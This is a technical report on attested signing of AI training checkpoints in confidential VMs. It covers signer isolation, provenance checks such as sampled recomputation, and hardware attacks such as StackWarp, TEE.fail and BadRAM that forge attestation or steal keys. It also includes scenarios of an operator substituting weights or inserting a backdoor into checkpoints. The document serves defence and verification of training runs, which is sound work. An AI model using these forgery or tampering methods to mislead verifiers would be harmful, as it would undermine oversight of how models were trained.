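The host's operating system handles only encrypted frames, so it can't change a weight without invalidating a tag. A valid set of tags shows that the weights came from a chip with this key, and the frame numbers prevent the host from swapping parts between two checkpoints. The training program could still write false weights, but Graphcore's compiler fixes the whole program before the run, and the design calls for the control unit to check a hash of it. A PyTorch job that compiles some of its code during the run is much harder to check this way.

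Each engine handles 16 GB per second, so a single one would need less than nine seconds for 140 GB, and it would do the work while the data was leaving the chip anyway. In the test with the largest model, the security features lengthened training by 3%, from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds. The smallest model ran 58% slower, mostly because the prototype took time to set up the engines.

The tags can't replace a public signature, though, because checking them takes the same secret key as creating them. A verifier with the key could forge a checkpoint and claim the chip produced it. Someone outsiders trust would have to check the tags and then sign the digest with an ordinary signing key.

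The prototype supported only one chip, but the 140 GB of weights in the running example would fill the memory of at least 156. It also didn't yet implement secure resumption or the check on the program's hash. The design doesn't protect against replay, so the host can present an old checkpoint as the latest one.

To use this method in an AMD or Intel VM, the GPU would have to tag the weights with a key that its driver in the guest doesn't have. In NVIDIA's design, as Vaswani and colleagues describe it, the guest's GPU driver sets up the secure channel, so a compromised guest kernel could probably change the weights after they arrive and before the signer reads them.

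### Should code that guards a key be able to read the guest?

A signer needs read access to guest memory if it computes the hash itself, but not if it only signs digests submitted to it. Developers disagree about whether the component that holds the private key should also have this access.

The argument for giving the signer access to the whole guest is that it could then do more than hash the checkpoint. Before signing, it could inspect the guest kernel for changes, as 00SEVen does, and refuse to sign if it found any. This would catch some attacks that happen after launch, which the launch measurement misses.

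In July 2026, Bottomley objected to a strict hierarchy, calling the access it allows "a security breach waiting to happen". His objection applies to the signer because it has to read requests from software that may be hostile. If an attacker exploits a bug in the signer, the damage depends on what the signer can reach.

Bottomley instead proposes starting the guest kernel first and having it launch the protected code, which he calls an enclave. The enclave sets up its own memory and a communication area, and the kernel then removes the enclave's access to most of the guest. Each side controls what the other can see, and neither ranks above the other. Windows requires a strict ranking for Microsoft's similar feature, but Bottomley thinks the hypervisor's driver could build that ranking from these simpler parts.

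In *TETD*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to privilege levels. They argue that the most privileged software is a single point of failure, and that every service a developer adds there makes it larger and weaker. Their system runs on Intel TDX and puts each protected program beside the guest kernel, with separate memory and its own virtual CPU. They name signing with a long-term key as one use. The protected program can run while the rest of the guest is paused, or alongside the guest at a secret, random address that an attacker would have to guess. In their tests, the system slowed the guest by up to 6.8%.

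However, TETD depends on the hypervisor to keep the two sides apart, so the program is no longer protected if the hypervisor helps a compromised guest kernel. TETD is therefore unsuitable for a checkpoint signer unless the verifier trusts the host operator not to cooperate with the training operator. The objection to large privileged programs still applies and is a good reason to keep file parsing and model tests out of VMPL0.

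Bottomley's argument is persuasive for a signer that only hashes a checkpoint, because the signer needs to read only one buffer. His argument is weaker against kernel inspection, which needs broad access, but the code that inspects the kernel doesn't have to hold the key.

### A read-only window

A developer could give the signer permission to read the checkpoint buffer and no access to the rest of the training software's memory. On AMD, a small manager would run at VMPL0, the signer at VMPL1 and the guest kernel at VMPL2. On Intel, the manager would be the L1 VMM, and the signer and the training workload would each have an L2 VM. The permissions could be the same on both:

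| Memory | Manager | Signer | Training VM while it saves | Training VM while the signer hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Full access | Read and write | None | None |
| Request page | Full access | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Checkpoint buffer | Full access | Read | Read and write | Read |
| Other training memory | Full access | None | Full access | Full access |

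An attacker who took over the signer through a bug would get the key and could read checkpoints, but could not change the weights or take over the guest kernel. The signer would still hash the bytes itself, so the window meets both aims for this one task. The signer's access to the buffer can stay the same throughout the run. Only the training VM's write permission has to change, once before and once after each hash.

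On AMD, the signer should run in ring 3, because in ring 0 at VMPL1 it could use RMPADJUST to remove the guest kernel's access to the buffer and stall the training. Ahmad and colleagues built and tested a similar arrangement for Veil's enclaves, which run in ring 3, one VM privilege level above the guest's operating system. A protected service keeps the enclaves out of the operating system by controlling their page tables. The tested arrangement did not include a signer or a window onto a large buffer.

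On Intel, a signer in its own L2 VM has no such power. But making the buffer read-only requires the same slow procedure as taking back a page, and L1 must not let the signer start hashing until that procedure finishes.

Complete mutual sealing would be too strict for a signer that reads memory, because it would also close the checkpoint buffer. The window is an exception that both sides accept in advance. Neither platform lets the guest kernel close its memory to the signer directly, which is what Bottomley proposes. The kernel would have to request the change from the manager, or the manager could apply a fixed set of permissions from boot. The fixed set is safer, because a verifier can review it as part of the measured code and a compromised kernel can't request changes.

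The manager, which runs at VMPL0 or in L1, is the remaining weakness. On both platforms, sealing can separate the signer from the training software, but it can't protect either one from a bug in the manager.

A developer who wants to inspect the guest kernel before signing could put the inspector in its own compartment, with permission to read the guest but no access to the key. The inspector would have to parse data that an attacker may have prepared, so it is more likely than the signer to contain an exploitable bug. An attacker who took over the inspector could read the training data and falsely report to the signer that the kernel is sound, but could not copy the key or alter the weights.

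Intel's limit of four VMs is just enough for L1, the training workload, the signer and the inspector. On AMD, the inspector and the signer could be separate ring 3 processes at VMPL1. The hardware would give both the same VMPL permissions, so a small kernel at that level would have to keep them apart with page tables.

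## Whether the signed weights came from the declared training

A signer that reads a checkpoint through a read-only window can hash every byte correctly and still sign a model that the declared run didn't produce. The hash supports a claim of byte integrity, which is that the signed bytes are the ones the signer read. A verifier usually wants to know the training provenance, or whether the declared code and data produced those bytes, and better hashing doesn't help establish that.

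Suppose the operator in the running example has used other machines to train another 70-billion-parameter model on a benchmark's test questions. The declared run reaches step 39,999 in the attested VM. The operator then loads the other model's weights into the eight GPUs, lets the training script take one more step and saves the checkpoint for step 40,000. The signer locks the buffer, hashes all 140 GB and signs the digest. The signer has worked correctly, since the GPUs held these weights and the declared code updated them once, but nearly all the training happened on the other machines.

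### The copy out of GPU memory

Since the signer reads only the copy of the weights in main memory, a compromised guest kernel can add a backdoor to that copy without changing the weights on the GPUs. Training then continues as before, with no jump in the loss for an engineer to notice. The H100's encrypted link to the processor, which Guo and colleagues describe, doesn't prevent this, because the link ends at the guest's driver.

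To detect either attack, the signer needs evidence of what happened before the copy reached it. Some of this evidence takes almost no extra computing, and some takes hours.

### Linking each checkpoint to the last

The signing record proposed for COCONUT-SVSM already includes the evidence that takes the least work to produce. A verifier can use its counter, step number and parent digest to detect a missing record, a changed order or a return to an earlier checkpoint, and including them takes the signer no noticeable time. The verifier would still accept the operator's false checkpoint, because the signer's only evidence that training continued from the named parent is the training VM's claim.

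When training restarts, the signer could hash the file that the training software loads and compare the result with the digests it has signed. This would catch someone who swaps the file between saving and loading, but not an operator who later loads other weights without telling the signer. Guo and colleagues measured 687 milliseconds for a SHA-256 hash of 1 GB, so hashing 140 GB would take about 96 seconds on one core.

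Guo and colleagues' *ExclaveFL* extends the links to code and data. Each task in a federated training job produces a signed record with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor builds a graph of the whole job by connecting two records wherever an output hash of one equals an input hash of the other. A connection is missing if someone alters a model between two tasks, and the graph has the wrong shape if a participant skips a task, such as adding noise for privacy. With 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, the auditor needs 19 seconds to check the signatures and build the graph.

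The training data is on a disk image. The kernel checks the image's blocks against a tree of hashes, and the record includes the tree's root. This check catches changes to the data set between rounds. In one test, sequential reads from such a disk had 62% lower throughput than reads from an ordinary disk.

The *ExclaveFL* prototype is the closest published system to a checkpoint signer at VMPL0. But its hashes come from the training side, so a compromised kernel could submit false but mutually consistent hashes.

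### Where Atlas gets its digests

*Atlas*, by Spoczynski and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It collects the digests with a sidecar, a helper container that follows the training pipeline through Kubeflow, a tool for managing machine-learning jobs. The sidecar submits signed records to a log that reveals tampering. Each record includes hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through the earlier stages.

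Spoczynski and colleagues treat the company that runs the pipeline as a possible attacker. They trust the hardware, the log service and the verifiers, and they rely on the confidential VM to protect the sidecar. The VM does protect it from the host, but containers in one VM share a guest kernel. If the sidecar and the training code run in the same VM, a compromised kernel can change an artifact before the sidecar hashes it, or change the digest afterwards.

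The log also stores known-good digests for comparison. These are useful for a published data set or base model, but no known-good digest exists for a newly trained checkpoint.

### Measuring the programs that ran

The launch measurement doesn't cover programs that start later, and a monitor at VMPL0 could fill part of this gap. Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, built one by modifying COCONUT-SVSM and a Linux guest at VMPL1. It works like this:

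1. A program asks Linux to make some memory executable. It may be starting another program, loading a library, or changing the permissions of a file it has already mapped.
2. Before Linux agrees, a hook in the guest kernel sends a request to the monitor, with the file's identity and the location of the code.
3. The monitor reads the code from guest memory and hashes it.
4. The monitor looks for the digest in its policy and returns "allow" or "deny", which the hook carries out.
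5. The monitor adds the event to a log at VMPL0 and extends a vTPM register with a hash of the new entry.

A verifier can check the log against a quote of that register. An outside party signs the policy, and a version number keeps the guest from restoring an old policy. Before the first policy takes effect, the monitor only records what starts, so the outside party can review the boot.

A checkpoint signer could include the current state of this log in every record. The verifier could then see which programs and libraries the guest kernel had reported by each save. This would expose a poisoned package that starts its own program or replaces a library.

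*PS-UIE* wouldn't expose an operator who swapped in other weights. It measures the Python interpreter but not the training script, which the interpreter reads as data, so a new script line that loads other weights changes no measured file. It also doesn't measure GPU kernels, because they don't need executable memory on the main processor. A read-only, measured disk image could cover the scripts, but every edit would require a new image.

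The monitor also refuses to make memory executable unless a file backs it. Attackers use unbacked memory to run code without leaving a file, but legitimate programs that generate machine code as they run also use it, so a training job that depends on such a program would fail.

Mao and Chang assume that the kernel's hooks report accurately. Their system therefore protects against a compromised training process but not against a compromised guest kernel, which can skip the request. Veil's protection for kernel code would make the hooks harder to remove.

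Mao and Chang use vTPM register 16, one of the two that ordinary software can normally reset. Unless their vTPM blocks resets, a compromised kernel could obtain a quote that matches an invented log. A checkpoint signer should use a register that the guest can neither reset nor extend.

With enforcement on, starting a 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long as without the system, and starting a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long. Loading one library took 1.7 to 3.3 times as long, depending on its size. An optional shortcut reduces the delay by letting the guest kernel reject files that are certainly not on the approved list, but it saves little time for a job that loads only approved files.

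These delays occur when code loads, so they should hardly affect a job that runs for days. The largest test file was 1 MB, but a training job's GPU libraries can total several gigabytes. At the 2 GB per second assumed earlier, hashing 4 GB of code would add two seconds to each start.

### Evidence from the GPU

A GPU in confidential mode can sign its own attestation report, which identifies the chip and its firmware and shows whether protection is on. The signer could request a report from each GPU at boot and include the reports' hashes in its records. This would detect an emulated GPU, outdated firmware or a disabled protection mode, and it adds very little overhead. But the reports don't show which GPU kernels ran or which weights they produced.

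The guest's driver also has to relay the messages. A fresh random number prevents reuse of an old report, but a compromised kernel might forward the request to a genuine GPU in another machine. Spoczynski and colleagues name weak attestation support for GPUs and other accelerators as an obstacle for *Atlas* too.

A hash of the weights, computed by the GPU itself, would be much better evidence. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes this as a way for governments to check rules on large training runs:

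1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses its work.
2. The firmware hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory and sends a copy of those weights to the host for storage.
3. It keeps the hash in memory that only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
4. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
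5. An inspector later examines a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript that matches each hash. The two sides retrain parts of it to confirm the match.

The snapshot times have to be random, because otherwise the developer could load false weights just before each snapshot. Shavit's figures assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. At that rate, the eight GPUs in the running example would take about eight snapshots in a ten-day job, and the chance of taking none would be e⁻⁸, or 0.03%.

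The guest's driver doesn't compute any part of these hashes, so a backdoor in its copy of the weights wouldn't change them. But a snapshot will rarely coincide with a saved checkpoint, so someone has to retrain from the nearest checkpoint to connect the two.

Shavit also describes several unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of GPU memory. The firmware also has no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The inspector has to trust the chipmaker's firmware, and an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the chip's protections, so the plan includes physical inspections. A checkpoint signer can't use any of this plan until GPU makers write and sign the firmware.

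### GOAT's enclave and the untrusted GPU

Without help from the GPU, the signer can have some of its work repeated. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, built an early system of this kind, in which an Intel SGX enclave supervises a GPU that an attacker may control:

1. The enclave checks the data set and sets the model's starting weights.
2. For each step, it chooses the batch of training examples and any other random values.
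3. The GPU calculates the gradients, which specify how each weight should change, and sends them to the enclave.
4. The enclave limits every gradient to a narrow range and updates the weights itself.
5. It selects some steps at random and recomputes them later, while the GPU carries on.
6. If it finds no violation by the end, it signs the model.

The signature covers this value:

SHA-256( SHA-256(weights), version number, SHA-256(data set), client's public key )

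A signature from an enclave that applied every update to the weights it hashed is much stronger evidence that those weights came from the declared training than a signature on a submitted checkpoint. The operator in the running example would have no opportunity to load another model.

Suppose the enclave checks each step with probability p, and an attacker falsifies k steps. The attack goes undetected with probability

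(1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 10%, an attacker who falsifies a single step escapes 90% of the time, and one who falsifies 66 escapes about 0.1% of the time. The enclave therefore limits the gradients to allow only small changes, so that an attacker needs many false steps to install a backdoor. In the experiments, attacks on randomly chosen steps failed altogether.

*GOAT* also has a fast test for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation. To check that A × B = C, the enclave picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For N × N matrices, the number of operations grows with N², instead of N³ for recomputing the product. Together with the sampling, this test made training 2 to 20 times faster than running it all in the enclave.

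The backdoor experiments used small image classifiers. In the running example, the GPUs would have to send the enclave 70 billion gradients at every step. At two bytes each, that is 140 GB, the size of a whole checkpoint.

### Recomputing a sample afterwards

Newer work avoids this transfer by separating the checking from the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which lets a customer audit a cloud provider's fine-tuning. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and divides the run into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers of the model over eight steps. It records the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of those values. The customer picks blocks at random, and a protected environment on an ordinary processor recomputes them.

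The untrusted provider computes all the hashes here, which is acceptable because the hashes only fix the record before the customer chooses what to check. A false record with a correct hash still fails when the protected environment repeats the calculation.

The provider must not learn the choice of blocks in advance, though, so an isolated signer is a good place to make it. The training code couldn't read the list, just as it can't read the signing key.

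Jin and colleagues measured these costs, with the storage given per 2,048 training samples:

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to recompute one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

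Storage is the main difficulty. At 206 GB per 2,048 samples, a job with a million samples would produce about 100 TB of records, which the provider has to keep until the audit. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would avoid sampling, but they are far slower. Jin and colleagues cite a system that can take an extra 15 minutes to prove a single output token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

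Recomputation can catch the operator's swap at step 40,000. Neighbouring blocks share the recorded values at their common edge, so the jump from one model to the other must fall inside a block. The jump affects every layer, so if the model has 80 layers in groups of four, 20 blocks would fail recomputation. Checking a random 1% of all blocks would catch at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or only about 18%.

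To detect a substituted model, Jin and colleagues suggest checking one group of layers at every stage of the run. In this example, that would be 5% of the blocks, and it would almost certainly reveal the substitution. For Qwen3-14B with eight-step blocks, a run of 10,000 steps would need 1,250 checks, which would take about 27 hours on one machine, but several machines can share the work.

A smaller change is harder to catch. If an attacker falsifies one block out of 1,000, a 1% sample finds it 1% of the time. Recomputation also begins from the declared starting weights, which Jin and colleagues assume are trustworthy. An operator who first trains a base model on the test questions and then honestly fine-tunes it in the attested VM will pass every check. For a run that starts from random weights, the signer can prevent this by choosing the random seed.

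### Why an honest recomputation can differ

The comparison can't require identical bits, because two computers may round the same sum differently. GPUs add thousands of numbers in an order that can vary, and the order affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

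*Hawkeye* (2026) lists the order of addition, the rounding method and the treatment of extremely small numbers among the unspecified details of NVIDIA's matrix hardware. The resulting numerical differences are tiny at first but can grow over a run until they change the weights and the model's behaviour. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs from different random starting weights reach different, equally valid models. It therefore limits direct comparison to short stretches of a run, with the starting state and batch order fixed in advance.

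One solution is to make the arithmetic reproducible, for example by logging rounding decisions so that another GPU can repeat them. *TAO* (2025) notes that this reduces performance and takes engineering effort. It instead accepts any result within an error limit set for each type of operation. If two parties disagree, a step-by-step procedure narrows the dispute to one operation.

Jin and colleagues also use a tolerance, which must be wide enough to allow differences between honest runs but too narrow to hide an attack. Larger blocks make such a tolerance harder to set because errors accumulate over a longer calculation. When they recomputed training in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the errors in the weights stayed small. For inference, bfloat16 required a tolerance so wide that an attacker could exploit it, and using 32-bit numbers instead cut the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A signed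 record should therefore include the tolerance.

### What the signer can truthfully sign

The signer is justified in signing "these weights are the result of running code C on data D" without qualification only if it repeats the whole run. The exact wording matters because a verifier may never look at the signer's code. In the table, d₁ is the digest of the checkpoint for step 40,000. A signer that makes several checks can sign several of the sentences.

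| Check | Sentence the signer can sign |
|---|---|
| None | "The training VM submitted digest d₁." |
| Hashing the bytes | "This signer read 140 GB from the training VM's memory, and d₁ is the digest of those bytes." |
| Link and counter | "This is record 20. The training VM gave the step number as 40,000 and named the checkpoint in record 19 as the parent." |
| Runtime measurement | "VMPL0 measured every program and library that the guest kernel reported since boot, and policy P permits them all." |
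| GPU evidence | "The guest kernel passed on fresh reports from eight genuine GPUs with firmware F and confidential mode on." |
| Weight snapshots, if GPU makers add them | "At a random moment, the firmware of GPU 3 hashed the weights in its memory and obtained h." |
| Sampled recomputation | "The training VM fixed its records before this signer chose 1,250 blocks. Recomputing those blocks with code C and data D, in a run that began from weights with digest b, gave the recorded results within tolerance t." |
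| Supervision as in *GOAT* | "This signer set the starting weights, chose every batch from data D and applied every update that led to d₁. It recomputed a random 10% of the GPU's steps and found no error." |

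## Attacks that cross the boundary around the signer

A verifier can trust the signer's statements only if two private keys stay secret. The signing key is in the confidential VM's memory, and the hardware uses the other, an attestation key, to authenticate the signing key. An attacker who obtains either key can forge statements without using the signer.

An attacker may start inside the guest, on the host, or with physical access to the server. Privilege levels and partitions protect only against attacks from inside the guest, and only if the privileged code has no exploitable bug.

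### Flaws in the privileged code

A compromised guest kernel can send the SVSM any request, so the code that parses requests is the most exposed part of the boundary. An attacker who exploits a bug in the part of this code that runs in ring 0 can take the signing key and control of the training run. They can also use message key 0 to get reports marked VMPL0 for their own keys. They can't get the attestation key, which stays in AMD's Secure Processor. A similar bug in an L1 VMM would have much the same effect on Intel.

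COCONUT-SVSM appears to have no published security advisories, which may only mean that few people have looked for flaws. Nobody seems to have published a current count of its code either. COCONUT-SVSM's development plan is more informative about the state of the code:

- The project already fuzzes parts of the code, which means feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs to provoke failures. The developers still have to identify which security-critical interfaces to fuzz.
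- They have formally verified some parts with Verus, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about Rust code, and want to cover more.
- They keep a list of unsound code patterns, which the Rust compiler accepts but which can still break memory safety. The plan calls the code that manages data for each virtual CPU "a constant source of unsafe and unsound behavior" and proposes rewriting it.
- The loop that receives guest requests is due to move to ring 3, with most of the parsing to follow later.

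The vTPM adds third-party code with its own flaws. COCONUT-SVSM's vTPM is based on the C code of the TPM reference implementation. AMD's list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes a June 2025 notice about a flaw in that code, CVE-2025-2884. A developer who signs checkpoints with the vTPM should confirm that their copy has the fix.

A fix changes the launch measurement, so verifiers have to stop accepting the old one. Otherwise, a dishonest training operator could launch the SVSM version with the known bug.

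### Attacks from the host

AMD's list has nine notices with "SEV" in the title from February 2025 to April 2026. Intel's TDX has similar problems, and the list also includes a May 2026 brief on TDXRay, a side-channel analysis of TDX. A side channel leaks information indirectly, for example through timing. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD excludes side channels from SEV-SNP's threat model but has added defences against several of them.

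Three recent attacks went further than leaking a little data. All three need control of the host's software but no physical access.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) attacked SEV-SNP guests from a malicious host on AMD processors up to Zen 5, the newest generation they tested. They recovered an RSA private key, bypassed an OpenSSH password check and gained control of the guest's kernel. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected. AMD released new microcode, the processor's updatable internal code, in July 2025 and published the bulletin in January 2026. AMD rates the severity as low or medium, depending on the scoring system, and records no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery of a private key.

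*Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack by a host that controls the server's boot firmware. The researchers forged attestation reports and ran a victim's VM in debugging mode, and none of SEV-SNP's mechanisms detected either. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products, but it lists firmware fixes for the same four EPYC series, including older generations. Updating all of them is safest. AMD released the server fixes in November and December 2025, several months before it published the bulletin.

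Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the most powerful of the three secrets. Their attacker has root access to the host and can replace the server's firmware. They extracted the root seed from EPYC 7003 processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The chip derives its attestation keys from this seed, so an attacker who has it can forge a report for any firmware version. Shen and Qin published their code. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws they used and issued a brief in May 2026. That flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, so a firmware update probably can't remove it from existing chips.

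This result also matters for the earlier prototypes, because the ephemeral vTPM, SVSM-KMS, Veil and TEEvisor all ran on EPYC 7003 or other processors of that generation. Their designs would carry over to newer chips, but a verifier shouldn't rely on attestation from the machines used in those tests.

### Attacks with physical access

BadRAM, a memory-aliasing attack from 2024, requires access to a server's memory modules and less than $10 of equipment. The researchers, quoted in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, faked attestation reports and could insert backdoors into any VM protected by SEV, including SEV-SNP. AMD published a bulletin in December 2024. According to Asad and colleagues, current firmware checks for this kind of aliasing at boot and records the completed check in the attestation report.

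Two later attacks use an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM works on servers with DDR4 memory, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD's September 2025 brief on physical memory aliasing is probably a response to Battering RAM.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended interposer attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. Besides this equipment, the attacker needs control of the host's kernel. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers.

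On Intel, the researchers extracted a key that certifies attestation keys, even though Intel's service rated the machine as fully up to date. They could then sign false TDX reports without using a confidential VM. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, so a signer that collects GPU reports can't rely on them once the processor's attestation has failed. On AMD, they took signing keys from inside a confidential VM. Both companies consider the attack out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, and Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change its memory encryption.

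AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor. AMD again considers the attack out of scope but provided fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. The Secure Processor holds the VM's encryption key and signs its attestation reports, so such an attacker might get both the checkpoint-signing key and the attestation key.

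The case for excluding physical attacks depends on who owns the server. A cloud provider with no interest in the training run has little reason to attach an interposer, but a developer that wants to mislead a regulator does have a reason, and if it trains in its own data centre it also has physical access. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain systems, which use protected hardware so that users don't have to trust the operator.

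### What privilege levels leave exposed

The signer at VMPL0 and the guest kernel at VMPL2 share a memory-encryption key, a set of processor cores and a Secure Processor. The permissions in the reverse map table restrict software inside the guest. A host that can decrypt the guest's memory can read the signing key as easily as the weights. Intel's L1 VMM has no special protection against the host either, because it belongs to the same trust domain as the L2 VMs.

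StackWarp probably affects the signer too. Zhang and colleagues' examples target ordinary guest software, but AMD doesn't exempt any privilege level in its description of the flaw, and code at VMPL0 runs on the same virtual CPUs as the rest of the guest.

Privilege levels therefore defend against the training workload, including its kernel, but not against a host that compromises the whole VM. They are most useful when the training operator and the host operator are separate and unlikely to cooperate. If one company runs both training and the host, it can bypass the privilege levels by attacking from the host.

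### A stolen signing key and a stolen attestation key

An attacker who copies the signing key can sign false records that validate against the public key the verifier has recorded, but can't use the copy to attest another key or impersonate another VM.

Someone who steals an attestation key can forge a report without breaking into the training VM. They write a report with the expected launch measurement, privilege level 0, debugging off and a hash of their own public key, then sign it with the stolen key. The report passes all the verifier's checks, although no such VM ever ran. The thief can't sign under the public key that the verifier has already recorded, but the verifier has to accept a new key after every restart, so the thief can claim that a restart took place.

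| | Stolen signing key | Stolen attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can forge | Records under one public key | Reports with any measurement, level and public key |
| Runs at risk | Those that used this key | Any run whose verifier accepts reports under the attestation key |
| Can the thief sign under a key the verifier has recorded? | Yes | No |
| How to recover | Revoke the signing key and attest a new one | Revoke or stop accepting the attestation key |

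How easily an attestation key leaks depends partly on where the hardware stores it. Guo and colleagues point out that AMD keeps its root attestation keys in a separate coprocessor, so an attack on the VM's memory yields only the keys that the hardware has attested. Intel signs quotes in an SGX enclave, whose encrypted pages are in the server's ordinary memory. TEE.fail therefore yielded an attestation key on Intel but only keys from inside the VM on AMD.

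On AMD, the consequences also depend on which attestation key the thief has. The usual one, the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), is specific to one chip and one set of firmware versions. AMD derives the alternative, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK), from seeds dedicated to each cloud provider so that the provider can move workloads between machines (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). A stolen VLEK could therefore cast doubt on reports from more than one server.

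### Constant-time code and ciphertext hiding

Constant-time signing code takes the same time and makes the same sequence of memory accesses whatever the key's value, so it protects against a host that measures timing or watches which memory the signer uses. Every signer should use it, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can read the key from memory or corrupt the signer's execution, as in StackWarp.

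AMD processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time, so a host that can read the encrypted memory can detect when a value repeats. This leak remains on older processors. Current ones support ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading the encrypted memory, and a guest can require it.

An interposer bypasses ciphertext hiding because it reads the memory bus directly. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from constant-time OpenSSL code on a Zen 5 system that supports ciphertext hiding. Signing less often wouldn't necessarily help, because a single signature was enough to leak Intel's attestation key.

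### Firmware version checks

A verifier can use the attestation report to reject machines without the StackWarp and *Fabricked* fixes. AMD gives these minimum values in hexadecimal:

| Processor series | Microcode, for StackWarp | SNP firmware, for *Fabricked* |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | DE (Milan-X: 47) | 1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 9004 | 56 (Genoa-X: 51; Bergamo: 1B) | 1C |
| EPYC 9005 | 51 (Turin Dense: 4E) | 5 |

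The verifier has to know the exact model, because microcode version 51 is recent enough for a Genoa-X but not for an ordinary Genoa.

The check is only useful if old firmware can't claim to be new. AMD enforces this with a chain of hashes. Each version v has its own seed, and

seed(v − 1) = Hash( seed(v) ).

The chain starts with the root seed, seed(255). Firmware at version 10 receives a value derived from seed(10), which is the root seed hashed 245 times. It can calculate the seeds for older versions but not for version 11, because nobody can reverse the hash. AMD repeats this for each layer of firmware.

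After a firmware update, a thief who has only an old VCEK can't forge reports for the new version. Shen and Qin's attack defeats this protection on the EPYC 7003 because whoever has the root seed can calculate every later value. A verifier that needs protection from the host operator should reject that series altogether. On other processors, version checks protect against flaws that AMD has fixed, but not against undisclosed flaws or an interposer.

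### A list of known chips

A forged report can come from any chip whose key the thief has, including one in a second-hand server. The verifier can limit this by recording the training server's chip identifier at the start of the run and rejecting reports from any other chip. This check can work with reports signed with a VCEK, which can identify the chip, but not with VLEK reports, which identify the cloud provider instead.

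Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain systems are adopting such lists, or checks that the hardware is in a secure data centre. A list doesn't help if the attacker extracts the key from a listed server. If the data centre belongs to the developer, someone independent would also have to control physical access, for example with seals and inspections.

### Short-lived keys

The signer can limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key by using a new key pair for each checkpoint. It could create the pair, have it attested, sign one record and erase the private key. An attacker who compromises the VM in the third week then can't sign with the keys from the first two weeks. Each attestation report takes less than 7 milliseconds, so 200 checkpoints would add less than 1.4 seconds in total. Changing keys doesn't stop an attacker who remains on the host and copies each new key as the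 signer creates it, and it doesn't protect against a stolen attestation key.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes a flaw in CoCoS, a confidential-computing system for AI. CoCoS tied its attestation to the connection's temporary key but not to the connection itself, so an attacker who extracted even this short-lived key could relay or divert the attested session. The flaw affected both AMD and Intel deployments, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.

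A checkpoint signer should similarly tie each attestation to the record as well as the key. It may then not need its own signing key, because a fresh report can authenticate each checkpoint. In the baseline, a compromised guest kernel could request such a report itself. Here the SVSM would build the 176-byte record, as the signer does, and put the record's 64-byte SHA-512 hash in the free bytes of a report marked VMPL0, which the kernel can't request.

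The VM's memory would then hold no long-lived signing key. It would still hold message key 0, and a host that stole that key could request false reports. Those requests have to go through the Secure Processor running the VM, so the key becomes useless when the VM ends, though a hostile host can postpone that by keeping the VM running. Guo and colleagues' proposal to keep no secrets in the VM's memory would remove this weakness too, if AMD made the necessary firmware changes.

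This method is less useful on Intel against an attacker with an interposer, because the key that signs the quotes is exposed to TEE.fail.

### A public log

Logging signatures helps expose a stolen signing key, but the log should also contain every signing key and its attestation report. A thief who uses a stolen attestation key to introduce a false signer then has to publish the false report in the log. The developer can recognise that it didn't start the VM in the report, and a restart that nobody else recorded would look suspicious. If the developer is the attacker, an outsider has to check the log against independent evidence of when the real VM restarted.

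The log also helps after a break becomes public. If investigators establish that the key was safe until a certain date, verifiers can still trust records logged before then. However, the log can't prevent a forgery or reveal one that replaces the expected checkpoint and appears at the expected time.

### A signer on separate hardware

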